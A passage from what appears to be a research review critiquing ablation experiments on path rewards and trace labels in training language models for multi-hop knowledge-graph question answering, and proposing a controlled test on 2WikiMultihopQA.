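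None of these experiments measures the damage from wrong traces. Yan and colleagues switched the whole path reward on or off, and that reward could help by encouraging the model to copy relevant triples even if some labels were wrong. Their edit-distance experiment changed the scoring rule but kept the same labels. Gao and colleagues' learned reward is more accurate than the simple reward for reaching an answer, but it also gives different scores to paths that the simple reward scores equally, so more groups produce a learning signal. Wang and Yu's judge doesn't use constructed traces.

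Yan and colleagues limited the path-reward ablation to CWQ and WebQSP, but they could have run a direct test on 2WikiMultihopQA, which comes with the triples behind each answer. They could train one model with the supplied triples as labels and another with labels from search-and-verify, keeping everything else the same. Any difference larger than the usual variation between runs would come from the labels.
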